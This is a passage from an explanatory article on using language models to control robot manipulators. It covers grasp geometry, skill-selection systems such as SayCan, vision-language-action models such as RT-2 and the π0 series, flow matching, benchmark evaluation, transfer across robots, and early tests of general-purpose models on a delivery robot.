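# Language models in control of robots, and what physical action shows about agency

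## What it takes for a robot arm to pick up a cup

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with machines that grasp, move and use objects. For most of its history, engineers programmed these machines for one job in one place, such as welding a car door, and had to reprogram them for each new job. Since 2022, researchers have tried to avoid this by using large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, and they acquire a good deal of general knowledge in the process. They can explain how to clear a table, and researchers hope a machine with an arm and a gripper could use the same knowledge to do it. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from preprints and company reports, some of them by firms that sell robots.

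How far the explanation is from the act shows up already in a very small job, the instruction "pick up the cup".

### From the words to the motors

Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper stands on a table, with a few cameras around it. The robot starts with readings from its joints and camera images, which are grids of coloured dots with no objects marked. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the controller of a simulated two-armed robot three camera views, twelve joint angles and the state of the two grippers, but no measured distances or list of object positions.

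The software first has to locate the cup in three dimensions. A single image shows the cup's direction but doesn't determine its distance, since a small cup nearby and a large one further away can cover the same pixels. A second camera, a depth sensor, or experience of how big cups usually are can help. An error of two centimetres can make the robot's finger hit the side of the cup and knock it over.

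The next step is to choose a grasp. The gripper could take the cup by the handle, by the rim or around the body, and the right choice depends on whether the cup is full, what stands next to it and what is supposed to happen afterwards. The grasp sets a target for the end effector, the working end of the arm (here the gripper). Three numbers give the target's position and three more give its orientation, and roboticists call the six together a pose. The software often states the target as a change from the current pose. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which each command contains a shift in metres, a rotation, and a number between 0 and 1 for how far the gripper should open.

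Motors turn joints, however, and no motor moves a hand to a place. Somebody has to work out which joint angles would put the gripper at the wanted pose, and this calculation is called inverse kinematics. A flat arm with two segments shows the idea. If the segments have lengths *a* and *b*, and the cup is at distance *d* from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle whose cosine is

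(*d*² − *a*² − *b*²) / (2*ab*).

If the arm's segments are 40 and 30 centimetres long and the cup is 50 centimetres away, the top of the fraction is 2500 − 1600 − 900 = 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. It can bend in either direction, so there are two solutions. If the cup is 80 centimetres away, the fraction is greater than 1. No angle has a cosine that large, so the cup is out of reach. Real arms usually have six or seven joints. With seven, there is normally a continuous range of solutions, some of which would make the elbow hit a nearby object such as a shelf.

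The software uses the joint angles to plan a path, then divides the path into small steps. Zhang and colleagues' system sends 25 steps per second, so its control frequency, the rate at which it sends new commands, is 25 hertz. Different layers of one robot can run at very different rates. A slow layer may select the next action once a second, while a faster one adjusts the movement many times in between.

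Up to this point the problem is mostly geometry. Once the fingers touch the cup, its weight, friction and stiffness matter too. The cup slips if the robot uses too little force, and a paper cup folds if it uses too much. The cup may also turn when the first finger reaches it, and the hand often blocks the camera at that moment. Planning ahead is therefore of limited use, and most robots work in a closed loop, sensing the result of each movement and using it to choose the next. An open-loop robot would continue the lift whether or not it was holding anything. Zhang and colleagues' software supports closed-loop control by returning new images after every accepted command, along with the gap between the pose requested and the pose reached.

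A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. Engineers can write a policy by hand, which works well for a fixed cup in a fixed place, but for cups in general they mostly train a network instead. The usual method is imitation learning, in which they train the network on recorded demonstrations to produce the movement that the demonstrator made in each situation. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, where a person steers the robot remotely, with a hand controller or a second arm, while a computer records the images and the movements. Collecting demonstrations this way is slow. The trained policy's errors also tend to grow, because a small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstrator was in, where the network has no example to imitate. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error against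 a reward for success.

Even a toddler can pick up a cup, but robots still struggle to do it, although a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argued that machines reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than a one-year-old's level in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do both without being aware of the work, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like effort. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. A more practical reason to expect language models to struggle is that people rarely write down what their hands do. There are countless descriptions of making tea but hardly any of how firmly to hold a wet mug. Zhang and colleagues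 call an implicit grasp of contact, force and collision "physical commonsense", and it is an open question how much of it a model can get from text and pictures.

### Choosing among ready-made skills

In the first robots to use language models, the model only chose which task the robot should do next. The robot had already been trained to do a few hundred short tasks, so the model didn't have to work out how to move the arm.

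Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built such a system at Google and named it SayCan. They started from the observation that a language model on its own gives sensible advice that a particular robot cannot follow. Told of a spilled drink, it may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. SayCan therefore does not use whatever text the model would freely write. Each skill has a short label, such as "find a sponge", and the language model supplies only the probability of each label as the next line of a plan for the instruction. That number stands for how useful the skill would be. A separate network, which learned from past successes and failures, looks at the camera image and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

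score of a skill = p(label | instruction) × p(success | present situation, label)

Multiplying makes sense if we assume that a failed skill gets the robot nowhere and that a successful one helps only if it was the right skill to try. The chance that a skill makes progress on the instruction is then proportional to the product.

In this example, a robot is told "bring me the cup" while it faces a counter with a sponge on it and no cup in view. The numbers are invented.

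| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find the cup | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would grab at a cup that is not there, and if it used only the success estimates, it would pick up the sponge. The product of the two is highest for "find the cup". When the robot has found the cup, SayCan adds that label to the plan and scores everything again. The usefulness of "find the cup" is now low, say 0.05, while "pick up the cup" has a usefulness of 0.70 and, with the cup in front of the gripper, a chance of success of 0.85. Its product, 0.595, is by far the highest. The cycle repeats until the highest-scoring label is "done".

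Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with 101 instructions on a wheeled robot with one arm. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been learned, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, SayCan planned correctly for only 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. When the researchers replaced the language model, PaLM, with a weaker one called FLAN and kept the rest, the robot carried out 61% of the instructions instead of 74%. That comparison did a lot to interest people in the approach because it suggested that robots would improve whenever language models did.

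By contrast, in a smaller test in the same work, Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers and gave the robot 21 requests that needed them. SayCan planned all 21 correctly, but the robot completed only a third. A better language model could not have helped with the rest, because the plans were already correct. The test is small, but it is a very clear example of Moravec's paradox.

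SayCan also had no direct report of whether a skill had worked. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added text to the language model's input saying whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view, so that the model could use this information when planning. Across 120 runs in a real kitchen, in some of which a person deliberately spoiled the robot's attempts, the success rate rose from 30.8% with SayCan to 60.4%. People supplied the object descriptions in those runs, so part of the gain depended on human perception. Huang and colleagues also wrote that the robot's skills can still limit its performance, however good the planning is.

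*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model more direct control of movement by having it write short programs for the robot. To shift a drinks can a little to the right, a program keeps moving the gripper towards the can until the can is in the gripper, closes the fingers, reads the gripper's position, moves it ten centimetres to the right and lets go. The model supplies the numbers, so no one has to train a skill called "move a bit to the right". In simulated table-top tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the programs succeeded in 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of those that needed spatial reasoning, while a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations succeeded in almost none. But the programs can only call functions that exist, and someone other than the model had to write the ones that detect objects and pick them up.

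SayCan's language model received only text, with no images of the kitchen. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder that turns images into the same kind of vectors that a language model uses for words, so that a picture can be placed in the middle of a sentence. The output was still text. On a table-top robot, PaLM-E produced a short instruction about once a second, and a separate policy turned these instructions into movements at 5 hertz.

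In all three systems, the language model left the grasp to a separate controller. SayCan and PaLM-E used trained policies, and Code as Policies used scripted routines in its pick-and-place tests, although it also showed that a language model could write simple feedback controllers. The language model chose picking up the cup as the next step, and sometimes chose where to put it. The separate controller determined where to place the fingers, how to approach the cup and what to do when it slipped. RT-2, a Google model from later in 2023, was an early attempt to remove that division.

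### How researchers test robots

Claims about robots rest mostly on the success rate, which is the share of trials that meet the full condition for success. A trial is a single attempt at a task from a fresh starting arrangement. If the cup has to end up on the shelf and the robot drops it just short, the trial counts as a failure, the same as if the arm had never moved.

Many benchmarks therefore add a score with partial credit. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into subtasks and each subtask into events, such as grasping the object, holding it over the target and releasing it, and gives a share of the points for each event. The best policy tested, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 28.0% of the time and scored 0.43 out of 1. On the most complex tasks, its success rate fell to 13.5%, but it scored 0.44, slightly above its 0.39 on the simple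 ones. Longer tasks offer more chances to earn points before the policy fails, so the complex tasks look easier than the simple ones if judged by score alone.

The success rate also leaves out mistakes made along the way. Yang and colleagues show a successful trial in which the robot had first grasped the wrong object. The rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it cannot recover from them.

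Simulated trials are cheap, fast and easy to repeat, but they are weakest on the hardest parts of picking up a cup, because simulators do not fully capture rich contact, imprecise motors or noisy cameras (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). Trials on real hardware include all of these, but they are slow, expensive and difficult for another laboratory to reproduce. They can also damage equipment, as unsafe movements did in Zhang and colleagues' trials. Studies on real robots therefore tend to run few trials. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not been peer reviewed, found that many such studies report only 10 to 20 per task. If a robot succeeds in 15 trials out of 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. Only 16.7% of the surveyed papers report such an interval.

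The choice of benchmark matters even more than the number of trials. The survey focuses on vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn images and instructions into movements. They are trained on robot data, usually starting from a model that already handles pictures and text. Several recent VLAs have reported average success rates above 98% on LIBERO, one of the most widely used benchmarks. Because LIBERO is simulated, these scores alone don't show that picking things up is a solved problem for physical robots.

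*LIBERO* (2023), by Bo Liu, Yifeng Zhu and colleagues, presented the benchmark as a testbed for lifelong learning, the study of how a robot can apply what it learned on earlier tasks to later ones. As a general test, it is flawed because the training and test scenes are often nearly identical, as Yang and colleagues point out. A policy can do very well by fitting those scenes closely. The leading models also score within about two percentage points of one another, a gap that the choice of random seed could produce.

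RoboLab and RoboDojo are both designed to rule out that kind of success. RoboLab has 120 pick-and-place tasks in simulation, and the policies it tests have trained only on recordings from real robots, so the simulated scenes are new to them. The tasks are similar to picking up a cup, and the best policy, π0.5, scored 28.0%. Yang and most of her colleagues work at NVIDIA, but the results don't favor the company's own robot model, GR00T N1.6, which scored 7.2%.

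RoboDojo, a broader benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: coping with new scenes, memory, precision, long sequences, and instructions in open-ended language. In the first group, the table may hold up to 25 objects unrelated to the task. In one of the memory tasks, an object disappears on a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belong to the RoboDojo team, report that on 10 September 2026 the best of the 40 public policies on the simulated tasks was DM0.5, with an average success rate of 19.34%. DM0.5 succeeded in 47% of the memory trials but in only 2% of those with open-ended instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no robot policy behind it, averaged 22.48%.

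The 98% and 19% success rates come from different models, and RoboDojo includes tic-tac-toe, pouring liquids and putting tubes into a rack because its designers wanted tasks that current policies fail. The gap therefore doesn't show that robots drop four out of five cups. Still, it is too wide to interpret a success rate without knowing what the robot had practised, and the RoboLab result suggests that even ordinary pick-and-place is far from reliable in an unfamiliar scene.

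Researchers disagree about what will close the gap. Some think language models should themselves be trained on robot movements. Others think a sufficiently capable general-purpose model can steer the arm without such training. A third view is that robots need models that predict how the physical world will respond to their actions. A fourth is that the bottleneck is dexterity, a problem that touch sensors and patient engineering will solve. Behind the technical dispute is an older philosophical question about what would make a machine that reaches for a cup an agent, and whether having an arm helps settle the matter.

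## The view that language models should be trained on robot movements

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and many university laboratories want one network to both interpret instructions and control the robot's movements. They build vision-language-action models (VLAs) by taking a vision-language model, which has learned to answer questions about pictures mostly from web data, and training it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements.

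Part of their case is that a movement depends heavily on what the camera shows. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement of one such model, gives the example of a robot that must pick up an unfamiliar spoon by the handle and an unfamiliar plate by the edge in a pile of dirty dishes. A planner that passes on only the words "pick up the plate" leaves out nearly all the information needed to place the fingers, such as which part of the edge is free. If one network both recognises the plate and moves the arm, this information doesn't have to be put into words.

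The other reason to start with a language model is that robot data is hard to collect. According to *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025), Google needed 17 months and 13 robots to collect the 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an earlier robot policy. Pictures and text from the web take far less effort to collect. If a network has already learned from them what a plate is, engineers can use the scarce robot data to teach it how to move.

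### Movements written as tokens

Google's RT-2 represented robot movements as tokens, the words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that a language model uses to generate text. The researchers divided the range of each movement dimension into 256 equal intervals and assigned a token to each interval. A command to the arm was then a string of eight whole numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation, one for the gripper and one that could end the attempt. The researchers could train the model on these strings exactly as on text, and they mixed in web data so that the model would keep what it had learned from the web.

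Rounding makes the commands slightly less precise. Suppose a command can shift the gripper by up to 10 cm in either direction, a range of 20 cm. Each of the 256 intervals is 200 mm / 256 ≈ 0.8 mm wide, so if the robot aims for the middle of an interval, it is at most 0.4 mm off. That is accurate enough to pick up a cup, but not to thread a needle. In closed-loop control the errors also don't add up, because each command starts from the position the robot has actually reached.

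Speed is a bigger problem, since a language model produces its tokens one after another. The mobile robots that π0.5 controls need 18 or 19 numbers for each movement and receive 50 movements a second. In RT-2's format, one second of motion would take at least 900 tokens. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), learned from nearly a million demonstrations, but Zhang, Qi and Zheng report that it produces only 3 to 5 movements a second. The usual training loss also suits movements poorly, because it ignores how far a wrong token is from the correct one. It depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct token, so it penalizes probability placed one interval away as much as probability placed a hundred intervals away.

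Researchers have fixed some of this. A tokenizer called FAST compresses a stretch of movement into fewer tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, a later method for adapting OpenVLA to a particular robot, drops movement tokens and computes all the numbers at once. This made the model about 43 times faster and raised its score on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%. The gain in speed is more convincing than the higher score, because LIBERO has weaknesses as a test.

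RT-2's lasting contribution was to show that training on web data could affect what a robot arm did. The robot could respond to objects and instructions that no demonstration had covered, using movements it had already learned. The web data therefore mostly helped it choose what to reach for.

### Movements made from noise

Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) instead adds a second, smaller set of weights, the action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert outputs movements as decimal numbers. It has 300 million of π0's 3.3 billion parameters and can use the larger model's internal representation of the images and the instruction.

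The obvious training method, having the model predict the demonstrator's movement and penalising the squared error, goes wrong when demonstrators differ. Suppose a bottle stands in front of the cup, and half of the demonstrators go round it 10 cm to the left and the other half 10 cm to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which is zero sideways movement, so the gripper hits the bottle.

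π0 uses flow matching instead, a method that also generates images. The action expert learns to turn random noise into a movement in several small steps. For each training example, the software takes a recorded movement *A*, draws random noise *ε* from a normal distribution and picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1. Then it mixes the movement and the noise:

*A*<sup>*τ*</sup> = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstration. As *τ* grows, the mixture moves along a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, and its velocity is the derivative with respect to *τ*, which is *A* − *ε*. The action expert receives the mixture, *τ*, the robot's observations *o* and the instruction *ℓ*, and has to predict this velocity. If *v* is its prediction, the loss is

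*L* = E ‖*v*(*A*<sup>*τ*</sup>, *τ*, *o*, *ℓ*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

where E stands for the average over demonstrations, noise and values of *τ*. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which applies the method to a model with 552 billion parameters, states the target with this sign. The technical paper on π0.5 prints it as *ε* − *A*, which points from the demonstration back to the noise, so anyone who follows that formula has to subtract the velocity instead of adding it.

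A squared error still makes the network predict an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced this particular mixture. When little noise is left, the mixture shows whether the demonstrator went left or right, so the average no longer includes the other route and doesn't steer the gripper into the bottle.

At run time there is no demonstration. The software starts from pure noise, asks the action expert for the velocity, moves a small step in that direction and repeats, a procedure that *ACG* (2025), a study of how to make such movements smoother, describes as forward Euler integration. With *n* steps, each one is

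*A* ← *A* + *v* / *n*

In the bottle example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the first draw is 5 cm to the right. With five steps, a perfectly trained action expert would move this value to 4.0, 3.3, 3.4, 6.0 and finally 10.0 cm. The value drifts towards the middle at first, while both routes are still plausible, and then moves out to the route on the right. A draw of 5 cm to the left would end at 10 cm on the left, so the gripper misses the bottle in both cases.

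π0.5 takes ten such steps, its successor π0.7 takes five and ScaleVLA takes four. The large vision-language model has to process the images only once, because information flows from it to the action expert and never back, so only the small network runs repeatedly. Even so, the repetition causes delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tries to make the task easier by starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise.

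The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. π0's chunks have 50 steps, which cover one second of motion at 50 steps a second, or 2.5 seconds on a heavier industrial arm that runs at 20 steps a second. Robots usually carry out only part of a chunk before the model computes a new one. π0.7 uses the first 15 or 25 steps, so at 50 steps a second new images can change the motion every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the cup starts to slip just after the cameras take their images, the arm continues as planned for at least that long. Chunks also reduce the number of separate decisions the model makes. *Rho* (2026), which applies the same recipe to a language model of the Phi family, gives this as a reason for using chunks, since fewer decisions can slow the build-up of errors in imitation learning.

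Zhang, Qi and Zheng tested π0, two other VLAs and ACT in a simulator and on a two-armed robot. ACT is a small network that takes no instructions, and they trained it from scratch on each task. π0 performed best when objects were new or in new places, seemingly because of its large-scale pretraining. ACT was the most stable when the test matched the training. The models often narrowly missed a grasp or let go too early.

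### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Most tests of VLAs up to 2025 took place in rooms that closely resembled those in the training data. Physical Intelligence designed π0.5, released in April 2025, to work in homes that had contributed no training data. The robots it controlled had wheels, two arms, a body that moved up and down, and four cameras.

The company had about 400 hours of recordings from such robots, made in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes the rest. Some came from lighter arms that the team could carry into many more homes and fix to a surface, and some came from various laboratory robots doing jobs such as folding shirts. The mixture also included web pictures with captions, questions or marked objects, and robot recordings in which people had labelled each stage of a task,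 such as "pick up the pillow" when cleaning a bedroom. In the second phase, the team added examples in which a person had talked a robot through a task step by step.

π0.5's two training phases also combine the two ways of representing movement. In the first phase, which lasted 280,000 steps, the model learned movements as FAST tokens, an approach similar to RT-2's, because a network learns faster that way. The second phase, which lasted 80,000 steps, added an action expert trained by flow matching, the method π0 uses to produce movements, because it runs faster on the robot.

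Before it moves, π0.5 writes down what to do next. Asked to clean a bedroom, it looks at the camera images and produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and the action expert then generates a chunk of movement for that subtask. In symbols, with *ℓ* for the overall instruction, *s* for the written subtask, *o* for the observations and *a* for the chunk, the model splits the problem like this:

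p(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = p(*a* | *o*, *s*) × p(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The overall instruction doesn't appear in the first factor, so the action expert uses only the subtask and the observations. Choosing a subtask is similar to SayCan's choice of a skill, except that π0.5 has no fixed list of skills and the same network both chooses the subtask and produces the actions.

Black and colleagues tested whether writing subtasks helps π0.5. Over four household tasks, the model scored highest when it wrote its own subtasks. A version that had trained on subtasks but didn't write any while working came second. Scores were lower when a human expert chose the subtasks, and lowest when GPT-4 selected them from a list of common ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from the labelled training examples, and writing the subtasks added a smaller amount.

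For the main test, the researchers took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. In each home, the robots had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials per task. The researchers also ran tests in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where conditions were easier to repeat, and found that scores there were representative of those in the real homes. The scores include partial credit. In the dishes task, for example, the robot gets one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would score 50%. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, and in demonstrations the robot cleaned for 10 to 15 minutes at a stretch.

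In a narrower test, set in two unfamiliar kitchens, the researchers put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one of them into a drawer or a sink. They placed the right object further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time at most. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 chose correctly in 86% of trials with familiar kinds of object and put the object in the right place in 83%. With kinds that were missing from the robot data, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles, both figures were 94%. Unfamiliarity itself is very unlikely to explain the higher figures. The unfamiliar objects only had to go into a drawer, and they may have been easier to grip.

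These are strong results, since the model had no experience of the rooms and, in the second case, little or none of handling such objects. But they come from the company's own robots, which are the same type as those in the training data. On RoboLab's simulated tasks, π0.5 failed most of the time. In the homes, it failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Training in more homes raised its scores, eventually to roughly the level of a version trained in the test homes themselves.

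### New tasks from old parts

π0.5 did familiar jobs in unfamiliar places. With π0.7, in April 2026, Physical Intelligence claimed early signs of something harder, compositional generalization. This is the ability to combine skills learned separately into a task that was never in the training data. A robot that has opened ovens and has picked up vegetables would show it by loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Language models do this all the time, for instance when they write a recipe in the form of a legal contract, but earlier VLAs mostly generalized to new objects and places.

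π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to the action expert. Its larger part learns from FAST tokens, and the training procedure blocks the action expert's errors from changing it. *π∗0.6* (2025), an earlier model that improved through practice, used the same precaution. ScaleVLA also updates only the action head during this stage of training.

The main change in *π0.7* is in its prompts. Ai, Amin and colleagues wanted to train on all their data, including clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier models. A network that imitates all of this indiscriminately learns a mixture of good and bad habits, so they labelled each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked when the robot was making a mistake. At run time the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The prompt can also include a picture, generated by a separate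 model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture can show, for example, how to hold the door handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify.

Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 on several short tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. Given a plain instruction, the robot could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a rice cooker, wipe headphones or a ruler with a cloth, and spin objects such as a desk fan. The longer tasks were loading an air fryer, emptying one, and toasting a bagel in a toaster oven. A single instruction was not enough for these, since they have many stages and can last up to five minutes. Nobody had to steer the arm to teach the robot these tasks, but a person had to break them into steps and coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then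 used transcripts of the coaching to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with this model as with a human coach.

π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on tasks from its training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on known tasks with a robot that hadn't done them before. On some familiar tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, it matched versions of π∗0.6 that had each specialised in one task through reinforcement learning. This result is less impressive because π0.7's training data included recordings of those specialists at work.

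It is difficult to say how new the tasks were, because Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data is too large and varied to rule out related behaviour under another label. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside robot datasets. The researchers argue that recombining familiar parts is what compositional generalization means, and that a user who wants a sweet potato cooked won't care where the parts came from. That is reasonable for a product, but the result would be stronger evidence about what the model has learned if someone could show how much the nearest training example differed from the test.

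In another experiment, they trained one version of the model without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on some of the short new tasks, although both had the same amount of data, as we'd expect if the model builds new behaviour out of many different pieces. They also asked the robot to reverse a habit in the data by putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Earlier models tended to follow the habit, but π0.7 did considerably better, so the instruction did influence its movements. When the task was to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of what it had practised, it needed the generated pictures as well as the instruction.

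### Moving to a different robot

A robot model would be far more useful if its skills carried over to other machines. When Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, one of its central claims was that the model's skills do carry over. The system uses one model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to reason about the scene and plan in words, and a VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, to turn each instruction into movement, whereas π0.5 does both with one network. Google DeepMind trained the VLA on recordings from several robots, including two-armed table-top machines and a humanoid, and reported that it could perform a task on one robot when the task had been recorded only on another.

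π0.7 provides the most detailed example of this kind of transfer. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms and had no recordings of it on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with the UR5e arms, with generated pictures in its prompt. It succeeded 80% of the time. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had folded shirts on the small robot but never on this one, each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. With about 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is roughly 63% to 90%, so the near-tie is approximate, and the operators would presumably improve with practice. But π0.7 wasn't simply replaying recorded motions. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth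 against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped from straight above, which suits the larger arm better.

However, π0.7's training data included other tasks on the same UR5e arms, such as putting a pouch in a backpack. The model had to combine a known task with a known robot, which is easier than controlling a robot it has no data on.

The main objection to VLAs concerns that harder case. Zha, Hancock and colleagues argued in *LAP* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) that even the best VLAs rarely work zero-shot on a robot that differs slightly from those in training. A new gripper or a wrist camera in another position can be enough to make them fail. This is plausible because VLAs learn to associate images with numbers that produced the right movement on particular machines. When the wrist camera moves a few centimetres, a cup in the same place appears in a different part of the image, and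 the numbers the model learned for that image send the gripper to the wrong place. Collecting data from every possible robot isn't realistic, since even Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled dataset, covers only a few dozen types.

The researchers tested five publicly available VLAs, including two versions of π0.5, on three single-arm robots that the models had not been trained on. One was a common Franka arm with an unfamiliar gripper and camera arrangement. Each robot had two tasks, such as putting an object in a container or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 trials per task. All five models scored 0%. On a fourth robot, whose standard set-up was in the training data, only the version of π0.5 given extra training for that set-up did well.

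A common response is to give every robot the same format for movements. Rho has room for up to 32 numbers, which can describe joint angles or gripper poses for one arm or several, and π0.5 fills unused places with zeros. This lets one network train on many machines, but several of the models that scored 0% already had a shared format. Zha and colleagues think the trouble is that the numbers are unlike anything in the vision-language model's earlier training. Their method, language-action pre-training, therefore uses a program to describe each recorded movement in plain English, for example "move forward 3cm, tilt forward 30 degrees". The vision-language model learns to predict these descriptions, while an action expert learns the exact motion by flow matching. The robot uses only the action expert at run time, so it doesn't have to wait for the text and runs at 25 hertz.

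LAP-3B succeeded in 52% of trials on the three unfamiliar robots. A copy of π0.5's design, trained on the same data but with FAST tokens in place of sentences, succeeded about half as often. The sentences helped even though they round distances to whole centimetres, which is much coarser than RT-2's tokens. This suggests that the larger model benefits from learning what a movement means in terms it already knows, and that the precision can come from elsewhere.

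The comparison also weakens the objection a little, because the copy with FAST tokens scored well above zero. The VLA design alone therefore can't explain the complete failure of the public models, and their training data and the conventions of their robots must have contributed. But a success rate of 52% on jobs such as moving an object into a basket is too low for use, and LAP-3B has only controlled single arms, on tasks without fast reactions or very fine positioning. For harder tasks it still needed demonstrations on the new robot. After 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, it got about halfway through the task on average. The other versions needed roughly 2.5 times as many demonstrations to match that. One author works at Physical Intelligence and contributed to π0.7, so the criticism comes partly from the view's own supporters. A laboratory that buys a different arm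 should still expect to collect demonstrations on it before a VLA becomes useful.

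## The view that a general-purpose model can steer the robot itself

Some researchers hope to avoid collecting those demonstrations by connecting the arm to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, which companies sell for writing, programming and office work. Such a model can already recognise a cup, estimate its position from pictures and explain how people hold one. It can also notice that an attempt has failed and try something else, as it does when it debugs a program. If these abilities are most of what control requires, engineers only have to describe the robot in the model's input and give the model a way to send commands. To use another arm, they would rewrite the description, whereas a VLA usually needs new recordings. The robot would also improve whenever the model did, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons unrelated to robots to improve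 their models.

### Tests before GPT-6 Astra

The first results were discouraging. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs gave language models a wheeled robot with no arm, so that the movements would be easy. The robot's own software drew a map and avoided obstacles. At each step the model received camera images and chose one command, such as driving a short distance, turning by an angle, going to a point on the map or sending a message. The job was to bring somebody butter. The researchers tested each model five times on each of the job's five parts and five times on the whole delivery. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building's layout also steered the robot with the same commands.

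| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
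| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37% and GPT-5 30%, and no model noticed in any run that the recipient had moved. In the route-planning task, the models kept picking points in a straight line towards the goal, even when walls were in the way. Claude succeeded in 60% of its runs of this task, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck, because its failed moves had let the robot drift around the corner. During testing, a model sent the robot down some stairs, and the models began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. These results counted heavily against the view, because the models failed at seeing, planning and dealing with people, where broad training should help most.

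One comparison in the table does favour broad training. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained further for reasoning about physical scenes, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30. But the difference is small, and Google DeepMind hasn't specified whether it built the robotics model on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Flash.

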